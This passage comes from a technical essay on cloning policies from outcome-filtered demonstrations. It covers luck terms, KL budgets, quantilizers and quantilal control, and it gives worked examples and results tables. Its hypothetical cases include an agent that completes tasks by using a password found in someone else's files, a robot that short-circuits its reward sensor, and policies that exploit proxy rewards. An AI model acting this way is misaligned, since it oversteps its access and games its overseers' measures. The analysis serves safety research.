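The first sum is the part of the budget that goes to choices, and the second is the *luck term*. Events follow the same rule as actions, so an event that doubles the pass probability is twice as common in the kept runs as in all runs. When the clone acts, the event returns to its usual frequency.

In a physics simulation, Rose and colleagues can exactly reproduce a filtered set of walks because each "action" directly chooses the next state, so the program controls the random moves too. Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, point out that an earlier approach to control made the same assumption. For a car climbing a hill in wind and rain, its solution would require the driver to "modify the weather". Bušić and Meyn split each transition into a part that the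 controller sets and a part that nature sets, and hold nature's part fixed, so the KL cost counts only the controller's part.

### The gamble

Suppose people choose equally often between a sure score of 1 and a gamble that scores 2 with probability 10% and otherwise 0. They average 0.6. A filter that keeps only the runs that score 2 has p = 5% and a budget of 3.00 nats. Choosing the gamble every time instead of half the time uses 0.69 nats, and winning it every time uses the other 2.30.

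The kept runs all score 2, but a clone of them always gambles and averages 0.2, a third of the human average. More data wouldn't help, because the clone has copied the choices in the kept runs perfectly.

A less strict filter works much better. If the engineer breaks ties at random, the results are:

| Fraction of runs kept | Gambles among the kept runs | Clone's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.60 |
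| 55% | 9% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 5% | 100% | 0.20 |

Keeping 55% of the runs removes only the losing gambles. A stricter filter also discards runs with a sure score of 1 but keeps every winning gamble. Keeping less than 10% makes the clone do worse than people. The cross-entropy method has the same bias toward actions that occasionally score very high, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this bias in policies trained to reproduce high scores.

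A per-action quantilizer ranks the two actions by their average scores, 1 and 0.2. With q = 0.5, it always takes the sure score and so averages 1.

The clone's hidden harm is still limited in this task. It gambles twice as often as people do, well below the filter's cap of 20 times. In longer tasks, luck can also push the clone past the cap.

### The rescue task

Suppose surgeons operate on 10% of patients with a rare tumor. The operation cures 90% of the patients who have it and causes severe bleeding in the rest. No one is cured without it. Only one drug can save a bleeding patient, and surgeons give it in 1% of these cases. The drug also causes nerve damage, which isn't included in the score.

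People cure 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 9.01% of patients. A filter that keeps only the cured cases has a cap of 1/0.0901 = 11.1. Every kept case includes the operation, and every kept case with bleeding includes the drug, so a clone always operates and gives the drug whenever there is bleeding.

| | Patients cured | Operation, bleeding and drug | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 9.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
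| Kept cases | 100% | 1 in 901 | 11.1 |
| Clone of the kept cases | 100% | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| Per-action quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 91% | 1 in 100 | 100 |

The clone cures everyone, but it gives the drug 1,000 times as often as surgeons do, about 90 times what the filter's cap allows. The kept cases stay within the cap because, by luck, bleeding followed only 0.11% of their operations, compared with 10% in reality. The clone's patients bleed at the real rate, and each time it responds as surgeons did in the rare cases where a bleeding patient survived.

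The clone also exceeds the KL budget. The filter uses 2.41 nats, of which the drug accounts for only 0.005 because very few kept cases involve bleeding. The clone needs the drug in one case out of ten, so the drug accounts for 0.46 of its 2.76 nats.

The clone can exceed the cap by any factor. If surgeons gave the drug in only one in a million cases of bleeding, the cap would still be about 11, but a perfect clone would give the drug ten million times as often as they do. The per-action quantilizer would stay at 100, its limit for any two decisions at q = 0.1. A real hospital's records would probably contain no case of bleeding treated with the drug, so nobody could predict what a real clone would do.

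The couriers' red light is a similar case. If a clone got stuck at the roadworks at the human rate, it would run the light 1,000 times as often as people do, even though the filter's cap was only 20.

### Experiments with lucky outcomes

Most research on this problem is about *return-conditioned* policies, of which the Decision Transformer is the best-known example. An engineer trains a model to predict a person's next action from the current state and the run's final score, then gives it a high score so that it acts as people do in high-scoring runs. Unlike a filter, this method also learns from low-scoring runs, but when given a high score, it selects actions in much the same way. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the resulting policy as the original probability of an action multiplied by how much more likely the target score is after that action.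 This is the filtered rule with a target score in place of a passing score.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested return-conditioned policies in random environments. In their gambling task, one action always scores 1, while another scores 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The data came from a policy that chose these two actions and one other equally often. A third of the runs that scored 1 had taken the action that averages −2.5, so a policy cloned from those runs averages −0.17.

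They also proved that a return-conditioned policy reliably gets the engineer's requested outcome only if the environment responds in the selected runs exactly as it does in general, which means the luck term is zero. Their proof assumes unlimited data and a policy that takes the whole history as input.

The other two tasks are games. In Connect Four, the opponent fails to place a piece in the rightmost column 20% of the time, so a player who simply stacks pieces there sometimes wins. In a simplified version of the puzzle 2048, the player has to build a tile worth 128. The table gives each method's best average score, where 1 is the maximum:

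| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conservative Q-Learning estimates the value of each action, and ESPER is the paper's own remedy. The Decision Transformer didn't improve when trained on all 5 million recorded steps of the game 2048 instead of 5% of them, as expected if luck was the problem. The Connect Four result is less clear. The Decision Transformer's score is 0.80 in the paper's table, but according to the text it never averaged more than 0.2. If the table is right, the Decision Transformer did better than Conservative Q-Learning, so estimating the value of each action isn't always the better choice.

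### How much randomness is too much

Even a little chance can make the guarantees useless over a long task. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved that a return-conditioned policy falls short of its target score by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

Here ε is the largest chance at any step that the environment departs from its usual response, α is the share of runs that reach the target, and H is the number of steps, each worth at most one point. If ε is 0.1% and α is 5%, a ten-step policy is at most 2.2 points below its target. With 100 steps, the bound is 220 points, which is more than the maximum score of 100. Cloning the best fraction of runs has similar guarantees, but learns only from the runs it keeps.

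The bound is a worst case, and many random tasks aren't so bad. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, people choose between two actions. They take the good one 1% of the time, and it succeeds 99% of the time. They take the other action 99% of the time, and it succeeds 1% of the time. A model trained to imitate only the successful runs takes each action half the time, which raises the success rate from 2% to 50%. The researchers count this as a failure because always taking the good action would succeed 99% of the time. By the standards of quantilization it's a good result, since a per-action quantilizer with the same ratio cap would also take the good action about half the time.

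Their experiments don't test the effect of luck, because every task in them was deterministic.

### Success rates and average scores

Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that imitating successful runs doesn't lower the success rate, even in a random environment, if the clone copies those runs perfectly and sees everything that mattered to the person's choices. The clone in the gamble meets both conditions, and it scores 2 in 10% of its runs, compared with 5% for people. Its average score is lower than theirs because the runs were filtered for a score of 2, which wasn't what the engineer wanted.

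*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for a single goal. The failures in the paper come from pooling runs by people or programs with different goals. In one example with two tasks, pooling the runs and then imitating the successes lowered performance by 13%. This has little to do with luck, but it matters to an engineer whose demonstrators had different goals.

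When luck matters much more than the choice does, filtering barely raises the success rate. Russo gives an example in which two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and people choose equally between them. A clone of the successful runs takes the better action 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Discarding half of the runs produces a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, but only 0.00005 nats come from the change in which action is chosen. A per-action quantilizer with q = 0.5 would always take the better action if its forecasts were accurate, but it would take about 20,000 tries of each action to tell with reasonable confidence which one is better.

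Russo describes exact success conditioning as a cautious method that can't cause a dangerous shift in behavior. This holds for the success rate but not for hidden cost, as the rescue task shows. In that task, the clone raises the cure rate from 9% to 100%, as the theorem allows, but it also gives the harmful drug 1,000 times as often. The theorem limits how far the clone's choices differ from people's, but it weights each state by how often successful runs visit it. Successful runs in the rescue task almost never include bleeding, so even a very large change in how the clone responds to bleeding barely counts toward the limit.

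### Averaging over similar runs

One remedy is to score each run by the average result of similar runs. In the gamble example, an engineer can group the gambles separately from the sure scores. The gambles average 0.2 and the sure scores average 1, so a filter that keeps the better half of the runs keeps only the sure scores, and a clone trained on them averages 1.

Longer tasks need a way to decide which runs are alike. ESPER, the method from Paster and colleagues, does this in three stages:

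1. Train a model to assign each run to a group. The assignments should help predict the person's actions, but they shouldn't help a second model predict how the environment responds.
2. Compute the average score in each group.
3. Train a policy to predict actions from the state and the group's average, then ask it for a high average.

Grouping the gambles into wins and losses would help predict whether a gamble wins, so the first stage penalizes that grouping. Grouping them by action gives the second model no new information, because it already has the action as an input.

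This remedy can also restore the ratio cap when applied to filtering. If an engineer keeps only the groups with the best averages, and group membership carries no information about luck, then chance events in the kept runs happen at their usual rates and the luck term is zero. A perfect clone of the kept runs then produces each run as often as the kept set does, so the cap of 1/p holds for the clone too.

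In the rescue task, the engineer can group cases by whether the surgeon operated. Surgery cures 90.1% of the patients who have it, and none of the others are cured. If the engineer keeps all the operations, including the failures, 10% of the cases remain. The clone then always operates but, like the surgeons, gives the drug in only 1% of cases with bleeding. It cures 90.1% of patients and gives the drug ten times as often as the surgeons do overall. The quantilizer cures 91% but gives the drug 100 times as often as the surgeons.

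Finding the groups is difficult. Paster and colleagues warn that ESPER may fail when no model can predict the environment well, that its training is sensitive to settings, and that many different groupings can fit the same data. A grouping that still reflects some luck would also weaken the cap, and the engineer might not notice.

### Running again with fresh chance

If the environment is a simulation, the engineer can replay a run's choices several times with new random events and rank the run by its average score. Suppose the engineer replays every run in the gamble example five times, ignores the original score and keeps the best 5%. A gamble now ranks above a sure score of 1 only if it wins at least three of its five replays, which happens 0.9% of the time. Gambles make up about 9% of the kept runs, and the clone averages 0.93 instead of 0.2, even though the filter is just as strict.

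Replaying fixed choices makes sense only when the choices don't depend on what happened earlier. A surgeon who gave a drug because the patient was bleeding wouldn't give it in a replay without bleeding. Whenever the replay takes a different course, the demonstrator has to make new decisions, which a program can do but a surgeon rarely can.

### Scoring by expected value

Russo suggests another remedy, which needs no groups or replays. The engineer rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps each run with a probability equal to its score. In the gamble, this means dividing the scores by two. The engineer then keeps half of the runs that took the sure score, every winning gamble and none of the losing ones. A clone trained on the kept runs takes the sure score five times out of six and averages 0.87.

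If runs are kept in proportion to their scores, an action's share of the kept runs depends on its average score, so a perfect clone never averages less than people do. But the improvement can be very small. In one of Russo's examples, 99 actions average 0.5 and one averages 0.9. If people choose equally among them, this rule raises the average only from 0.504 to 0.507. A moderately high threshold does much better, because the good action passes it reliably and the others often don't. At a very high threshold, the ordinary actions whose scores vary most pass more often than the good one, and the clone does worse than people.

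Keeping runs in proportion to their scores doesn't restore the cap. The rescue task has only success and failure, so this rule keeps exactly the cured cases, and the clone still gives the drug 1,000 times as often as surgeons do.

A per-action quantilizer also uses expected values. Its limit on each choice holds regardless of luck, although a few lucky runs can still skew its forecasts.

Judging individual steps could also help. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that one project discarded about 61% of its software-engineering runs because they didn't solve the task. In a sample of 20 unsuccessful runs, no more than 24% of the steps were mistakes. The method has a language model mark the good steps in such runs so that another model can learn from them. This would keep sensible choices that failed through bad luck, and a similar judge could mark reckless choices that ended well.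 But that judge would have to recognize recklessness, which is difficult when the harm isn't measured.

### Text and tools

The main defense of filtering is that much of what language models do involves no outside chance. When a model writes an answer, the only randomness is in its own choice of tokens, which a clone can learn. The luck term is zero, so a perfect clone reproduces the kept answers and their cap. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise identifies token sampling as an agent's main internal source of randomness. A model call gives the same output every time if the random seed and everything else about the call are fixed.

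*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) analyzes models that work with images and tools, and assumes that each tool always returns the same result for the same input. That assumption is reasonable for a calculator but not for a live web search. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) argues that assuming determinism is good enough for a model that reasons alone, but not when users and tools respond unpredictably.

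*AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests tool-using agents by introducing errors such as timeouts, rate limits, server errors and failed logins. If an agent makes 50 tool calls and each has a 1% chance of a random error, about 40% of its runs contain at least one error. If any error ruins the run, the filter uses 0.50 nats just to select runs without errors.

Engineers already filter runs of this kind in large numbers. *Marathoner* (2026) had a model called Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks with each of three agent programs, in test environments with network access. It then trained a smaller model on only the 40,820 runs that passed every test. If each program attempted each task once, about 26% of the runs passed.

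*WebResearcher* (2025) keeps research runs only if the final answer matches the reference. It then trains the model to predict its own words but not the results its tools returned, which is sensible because the model shouldn't learn to invent search results. But the filter has already selected for runs with helpful results, so the model still learns the choices that happened to go with them.

Luck can also come from the agent's own later actions. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) is about reinforcement learning that gives credit to single actions. A poor action that the agent has tried only once can get a lot of credit if the agent later recovers. The paper uses the agent's success rate, which rose from 12.5% to 88.3% during training, as a rough measure of this risk. The rate doesn't count lucky successes directly, but it is a plausible measure because a better agent recovers from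 more of its mistakes. The remedy is to give less credit to actions with few tries. With enough runs, the filter would credit these recoveries to the later actions that produced them, but luck from the environment would remain.

These agents can face a close equivalent of the rescue task. Suppose 5% of an agent's runs hit a failed login. The agent normally stops and reports the problem, which counts as a failure, but one time in 100 it uses a password it finds in someone else's files and completes the task. Half of the runs without a failed login succeed. The filter keeps about 48% of all runs, so its cap is only 2.1. Yet every kept run with a failed login used a stolen password, so a perfect clone of the kept runs uses one every time a login fails. This happens in 5% of its runs, 100 times as often as with the original agent. A per-action quantilizer with q = 0.1 would use a stolen password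 in at most 0.5% of runs if logins failed equally often.

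## How each method changes the states visited

Many harms belong to a situation rather than to an action: a car in a ditch, a bleeding patient, a frozen bank account. To limit them, an engineer needs to know how much more often a method gets into each situation than people do. The *state-visit distribution* gives these frequencies. Let dₜ(s) be the probability that a policy is in state s after t steps. Averaging over the T steps of a task gives the share of time spent in each state:

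d(s) = (1/T) · Σ dₜ(s).

If each step in state s has a hidden cost c(s), a run's expected total cost is T · Σ d(s)·c(s). Taylor's proof then works with states in place of actions. If a method makes no state more than K times as common as it is in human runs, its expected total cost is at most K times that of human runs, whatever c is.

For the trajectory filter, K is at most 1/p. Of the human runs that are in state s at step t, the filter keeps a share g, which is the pass probability from there. The kept runs then have to add up to one, so

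filtered frequency of s = human frequency of s × g/p.

Since g can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1/p at any step.

A per-action quantilizer can make each action up to 1/q times as likely as it is in the human demonstrations. These factors multiply, so after t steps a state can be up to (1/q)^t times as common as in the demonstrations, with no fixed ceiling as t grows.

Both limits can be checked in the ten-choice task, if the state is the step number and the number of better choices so far. People make the better choice at all of the first five steps in one run out of 32. Half of those runs go on to reach a score of 8, compared with a fraction 0.0547 of all runs, so this state is 0.5/0.0547 = 9.1 times as common among the kept runs as among all human runs. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 always reaches this state, which is 32 times the human rate.

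| Better choices among the first five | Humans | Kept runs | Quantilizer, q = 0.61 | Quantilizer, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 28.6% | 37.4% | 100% |
| 4 | 15.6% | 53.6% | 40.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 17.9% | 17.7% | 0% |
| 2 or fewer | 50% | 0% | 4.3% | 0% |

The quantilizer with q = 0.61 picks the better option as often as the kept runs do, but it visits both extremes more often.

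The quantilizer's ratio grows only when the state builds up from past choices. A shop's bank balance depends on every past refund, so the ratio can grow with each refund. A shower's temperature, by contrast, depends mostly on the tap's current position. If the latest choice alone determines the state, no state becomes more than 1/q times as common, however long the task.

### Mistakes that no kept run contains

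The filter's limit on mistakes also limits which states the training data covers. Every kept run in the ten-choice task has at most two mistakes, so a clone that has made three is in a state absent from its training data. What it does there depends on how its model happens to generalize.

Kept runs contain at most two mistakes, so a perfect clone of them would never make a third, but real clones make errors. If the clone errs on 5% of its choices after the second mistake, it makes a third in about one run in ten. This does little harm in the ten-choice task. It can be serious on a road, because the best drivers may never drift toward the edge, which leaves a clone of their runs with no examples of steering back.

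Ross and Bagnell analyzed this problem in 2010. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), they considered a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, and a clone that guesses the wrong action with probability ε. Over H steps worth up to one point each, the clone falls short of the demonstrator by at most about

min(H, ε·H²).

The square appears because a clone that can't recover from a mistake also loses points at every later step. Suppose a clone runs for 100 steps, each worth one point, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step. On average, it loses 0.1 points if it recovers at once, but 4.9 if it scores nothing from its first mistake onward.

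*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) adds that the H² factor in Ross and Bagnell's bound for behavior cloning can't be reduced. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) has a similar result for tasks without a fixed end, where a discount factor γ sets an effective length of 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles that length and quadruples the bound.

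Filtering also leaves less data. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* bounds a clone's error rate by roughly the number of states divided by the number of demonstrations. Keeping only 5% of the demonstrations therefore makes this bound 20 times as large, unless those demonstrations also visit fewer states.

More varied data isn't always better, though. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, measure the quality of a dataset by how closely the clone's state visits match the demonstrator's. They prove that

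KL(clone's states‖demonstrator's states) ≤ (1/H) · Σ (H − t) · E[ KL(clone's action‖demonstrator's action) ],

where t runs from 0 to H − 1 and each average is over the states that the clone itself visits. An early difference in behavior counts for more because it has more time to lead somewhere new. Training, however, reduces the difference only in states that the demonstrator visits. Outside them, it can be arbitrarily large.

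Their experiments added noise to robot datasets and measured properties of existing ones. More varied states didn't always go with a higher success rate. In several datasets of human demonstrations, clones often did worse when people acted less consistently in the same state. Filtering could therefore hurt because it removes recoveries, but it could also help because it may remove inconsistent behavior. The experiments didn't filter by outcome, so we can't tell from them which effect is larger.

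An engineer can also collect the missing examples. Belkhale and colleagues describe methods in which a person and a robot share control, so that the person demonstrates what to do in states the robot reaches. But switching control at random feels unnatural to people and makes their actions noisier. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that consulting an expert during training can't improve on behavior cloning in the worst case, although it may help in ordinary cases.

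The per-action quantilizer keeps the recoveries but is short of data in different states. Of 1,000 recorded runs of the ten-choice task, about two begin with nine better choices. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 always reaches that state before its last choice, so its model of human behavior and its forecasts there depend on about two examples. The filter has the same two examples, but only 3.6% of its kept runs reach that state.

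### Quantilal control

A third approach, *quantilal control*, limits state visits directly. Each state has a known reward R(s) and an unknown, nonnegative penalty P(s). The engineer assumes only that people incur a penalty of at most 1 on average. A quantilal policy maximizes expected reward minus η times expected penalty, under the worst penalties that fit this assumption, where η sets how much penalties matter.

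Let D(s) be the share of time that people spend in state s, and Z(s) the policy's share. If K is the largest ratio Z(s)/D(s), Taylor's proof limits the expected penalty to K. An adversary can reach K exactly by giving a penalty of 1/D(s) to the state whose frequency has increased most, and no penalty to any other. The policy's worst case is therefore

Σ Z(s)·R(s) − η · max Z(s)/D(s).

A quantilal policy stays out of states that people never visit, because the ratio there would be infinite.

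Quantilal control differs from ordinary quantilization because a policy may have to pass through other states to reach a good one. If it could spend its time in any combination of states, it would simply sample from the top fraction of human state visits, ranked by reward. Suppose cleaners spend 50% of their time in a corridor, 10% in a kitchen and 40% in an office, and only the kitchen has a reward. The top 10% of their state visits are all in the kitchen. But if half of every trip is in the corridor, a robot can spend at most 50% of its time in the kitchen, which is five times the human share.

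In the ten-choice task, quantilal control and the filter give the same result. A cap of 18.3 on every state also limits the final scores, so no policy within the cap can average more than 8.21. The filter reaches that average and stays within the cap at every earlier step. If the reward is the final score, the filter's policy is quantilal for any η between 0.012 and 0.066.

Quantilal control and outcome filtering differ when chance matters, because quantilal control uses the environment's real probabilities and can't select for luck. In the rescue task, suppose a policy can make no state more than 11.1 times as common as it is among surgeons. It can always operate, which is ten times the human rate, but it can give the drug in only 1.1% of cases with bleeding. It cures 90.1% of patients and gives the drug 11.1 times as often as surgeons do overall, compared with 100 times for the per-action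 quantilizer and 1,000 times for a clone of the filtered cases.

An engineer can calculate a quantilal policy with a *linear program*, which maximizes a sum subject to linear constraints. The version below assumes that each step counts for λ times as much as the one before. Its unknowns are x(s,a), the discounted share of time spent taking action a in state s, and V, the guaranteed value. The program makes V as large as possible under these constraints:

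1. The shares are never negative, and they add up to one.
2. The time spent in each state equals (1 − λ) times the chance of starting there, plus λ times the flow into it from all states.
3. The policy spends no time in states that people never visit.
4. For every state s that people visit, V is at most the expected reward minus η times the ratio Z(s)/D(s).

The fourth constraint applies to every state, so the state with the largest ratio determines V. The policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a) divided by the total time in s. Unlike a policy that only maximizes reward, a quantilal policy sometimes needs to choose at random.

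A computer can solve the program in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but supplying the inputs is harder. They include the result of every action in every state and the time people spend in each state, and recordings provide neither in full. A hospital couldn't list all its states, so quantilal control is currently more useful as a standard for judging other methods than as something to build.

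### What a memoryless clone preserves

A quantilal policy doesn't need to depend on the path taken to a state. This follows from an averaging argument that also applies to policies cloned from filtered runs.

Suppose 40 couriers reach a junction at the same time. Thirty came from the north and all turn left, and ten came from the south and all turn right. A memoryless policy that imitates them doesn't take into account where a courier came from, so it turns left 75% of the time. Each of the next streets still gets the same share of the traffic, but some couriers from the north now turn right.

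In general, let π be a policy that uses its whole history. For each state and step, define a memoryless policy by averaging π's choices over all the histories that lead there:

π̄(a|s,t) = E[ π(a|history) | state s at step t ].

Both policies start with the same distribution of states. If their distributions match at step t, the same share of runs takes each action in each state, and the environment responds in the same way, so the distributions also match at step t + 1. They therefore match at every step.

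In a deterministic environment, the kept runs are distributed exactly like the runs of some policy that may use the whole history. With unlimited data, a clone that sees only the state and the step number learns that policy's average action probabilities at each state and step. The clone therefore visits each state, and takes each action there, as often as the kept runs do, so the filter's cap of 1/p also holds for the clone when the hidden cost is a sum over states and actions.

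The clone needs the step number because we match the frequencies one step at a time in the argument. The environment has to be deterministic because some runs may be kept through luck that won't recur when the clone acts.

The result doesn't cover harms from combinations of actions that the state doesn't record. Suppose half of the kept nurses give one drug only in the morning, and the other half give another only in the afternoon. A clone that can't see the morning's records gives each drug half the time, as the nurses did, but gives both in a quarter of shifts. If the drugs are dangerous together, the clone causes a harm that no kept shift contained. Adding the morning's drug to the state would fix this. If the state includes the whole history, a cap on how often each state is visited also caps how often each whole run occurs.

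### False rewards

Choosing among states can also protect against errors in the score. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

If any reward could be wrong in any way, no agent can do well in the worst case, because it can't tell whether the shower or the useful work has the false reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most k of the n states have false rewards. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful, meaning that for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

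Their quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. The list has at least (1 − δ)·n states, of which at most k are false. Even if the false ones are worth nothing, the agent's average true reward is at least

δ · ( 1 − k / ((1 − δ)·n) ).

The best choice of δ is 1 − √(k/n), which guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √(k/n))². With one false state in 1,000, δ is 0.968, the list has at least 32 states, and the average true reward is at least 0.94 out of 1. By contrast, an agent that goes to the state with the highest observed reward could stay in the shower indefinitely.

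Choosing randomly among actions doesn't give the same protection as choosing randomly among states. Suppose one of 100 actions leads to an honest state with a reward of 0.99, and the other 99 lead to a false state with an observed reward of 1. An agent that mixes some random actions into its search for reward nearly always ends up in the false state. An agent that chooses randomly between the two states ends up there half the time. Choosing among high-scoring policies can fail in the same way, because many of them may get their reward from the same false state.

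The agent's baseline weights all states equally instead of following human behavior. It is therefore safe if false rewards are rare among all states, while quantilal control is safe if harm is rare in the states that people visit. Few real tasks let an agent stay in one good state forever. Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that chooses among policies with separate sources of reward, but they call it unsuitable for practical use because it has to evaluate every policy.

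### State limits and action limits in practice

*Correlated Proxies* gives a guarantee for state limits that action limits can't match. The paper assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the states and actions that a base policy visits. Measuring improvements in standard deviations under the base policy, it proves that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy improvement − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) ).

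Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' state-and-action visits. It equals the average visit ratio minus 1, so if the ratio is at most K, the divergence is at most K − 1.

The guarantee is fairly weak when selection is strong. For a single decision with r = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, keeping the best half of human choices raises the proxy by 0.80 standard deviations with χ² = 1, so the true reward rises by at least 0.25. Keeping the best tenth raises the proxy by 1.75, but with χ² = 9 the formula subtracts 1.8, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The true reward may still rise, because the formula covers the worst case.

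No penalty on the average difference in actions can guarantee this. Suppose drivers on a 1,000-minute trip have a 0.1% chance each minute of turning onto an icy road that they can't leave. A policy that doubles this chance differs from the drivers by only 0.0004 nats per minute before the turn, yet it spends 57% of the trip on ice, compared with 37% for the drivers. The paper's proof uses a similar example, with a state that can't be left. In its simulated task of managing blood glucose, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took patients far outside the healthy range.

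This is consistent with the bound from Belkhale and colleagues. Their bound sums the differences in actions, weighted by the time remaining, so unlike a per-step average, it grows with the length of the task. The impossibility result is another reason to measure total divergence, as Cohen and colleagues advise for language models.

When a model writes text without outside input, the KL divergence is the same whether it is measured over states or actions. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the divergence between state visits equals the discounted total of the divergences between token choices. This is no longer true once a user or a tool can respond unpredictably.

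The experiments in *Correlated Proxies* used penalties rather than hard caps. Here are the true rewards with chi-squared penalties, with higher numbers being better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no limit | Action limit | State limit | State-and-action limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −2.18 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −11.17 |
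| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −54.7 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.07 | 9.17 |

Limiting states worked better than limiting actions except in traffic control, where limiting only states did worse and barely improved on the base policy. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, limiting actions brought no improvement.

Each number is the median of five training runs at the best penalty strength. An engineer who can't see the true reward can't identify that strength, but state-based limits also did well over a wider range of strengths. State-based limits are harder to apply because nobody can calculate the state-visit ratios directly. The researchers trained a second network to distinguish the policy's visits from the base policy's and used its output to estimate the ratios.

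Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, compared three policies in each of four small grid tasks: a safe starting policy, one trained on the true reward, and one that exploited the proxy. They looked for a penalty strength that would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two, and found cases where no strength did.

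Real improvement also changes the states visited, so a penalty on that change penalizes improvement too. Suppose the starting, improved and exploiting policies have proxy scores of 10, 12 and 100, and their distances from the starting policy are 0, 1 and 3. No penalty makes the improved policy score highest, because it beats the starting policy only if the penalty is below 2 per unit of distance, and beats the exploiting policy only if the penalty is above 44.

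With a chi-squared penalty and one way of adding randomness to the policies, a suitable penalty strength existed in all ten repetitions of one task and in none for the other three. With another way of adding randomness, a suitable strength existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of repetitions on the four tasks. The calculation used finished policies and did not test training with the penalty. The starting policies were trained programs, whose behavior may vary much less than that of a group of people. If some people already do what the improved policy does, the improvement requires a smaller change in how often each state is visited.

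A hard cap wouldn't solve this problem either. If exploiting the proxy scores 100 and honest improvement scores 12, a policy gains most by exploiting the proxy as often as the cap allows, which is K times the human rate.

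## Whether a policy cloned from filtered demonstrations reproduces the filter

The trajectory filter's guarantee covers the kept runs, but the policy that acts is a clone trained on them. The clone reproduces those runs exactly under three conditions:

1. Every run starts in the same state, and each action always has the same result.
2. The clone sees everything that affects the chance of passing the filter or the choices people make.
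3. The clone's action probabilities match those in the kept runs exactly.

In the ten-choice task, a clone that can't see its own earlier choices still gets the filter's mean score, but it exceeds the filter's cap almost eightfold.

### Why an exact clone works

By the filtered rule, an action's probability is its human probability times the pass probability after it, divided by the pass probability before it. If we multiply these over a whole run, nearly all the pass probabilities cancel, because the one after each action is also the one before the next. This leaves

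S(a₁|h₁) · … · S(aₙ|hₙ) = D(τ) · g(end)/g(start),

where D(τ) is the human probability of the run, g(start) is p, and g(end) is 1 for a kept run and 0 for a discarded one. So a clone that follows the filtered rule at every step produces each kept run 1/p times as often as people do and never produces a discarded one.

For the flawless run in the ten-choice task, the cancellation is easy to see. Of the 56 kept runs, 46 start with a better choice, 37 of those continue with another, and so on:

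46/56 · 37/46 · 29/37 · 22/29 · 16/22 · 11/16 · 7/11 · 4/7 · 2/4 · 1/2 = 1/56.

The probability of starting with two worse choices is 10/56 · 1/10 = 1/56. The better option is then certain at each of the eight remaining steps, so the full run also has probability 1/56.

The filter's policy is also more complicated than the human one. People pick the better option half the time, regardless of their earlier choices. In the kept runs, the rate is 82% at the first choice, falls to 50% by the ninth for someone who has made only better choices, and is 100% for anyone who has already made two worse ones. The clone has to learn a probability for each of 27 combinations of step number and number of worse choices so far. *RvS* (2021), which studies policies trained to imitate the runs that reached a chosen score or goal, offers the same explanation for why such policies tend to need larger networks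 than ordinary imitation does.

Calculating the filtered rule directly is usually impossible, because a pass probability is a sum over every way the run could continue. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty for models that generate sequences. Any distribution over sequences splits exactly into next-step probabilities, but calculating them requires summing over everything that could follow, so a network learns approximations instead. Cloning needs no such sum because the kept runs already sample actions in the right proportions, though the sample is finite.

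### What the clone has to see

At each step, 46 of the 56 kept runs take the better option, so a memoryless clone of those runs takes it 82% of the time, whatever it has done before. In this task, the clone is therefore identical to the per-action quantilizer with q = 0.61, even though its training data was filtered by whole runs.

| Policy | Mean score | Runs scoring 8 or more | Flawless runs | Multiple of the human rate | KL (nats) |
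|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 5.5% | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| Memoryless clone | 8.21 | 74% | 14.0% | 143 | 2.24 |
| Clone that sees its previous choice | 8.21 | 75% | 11.6% | 119 | 2.29 |
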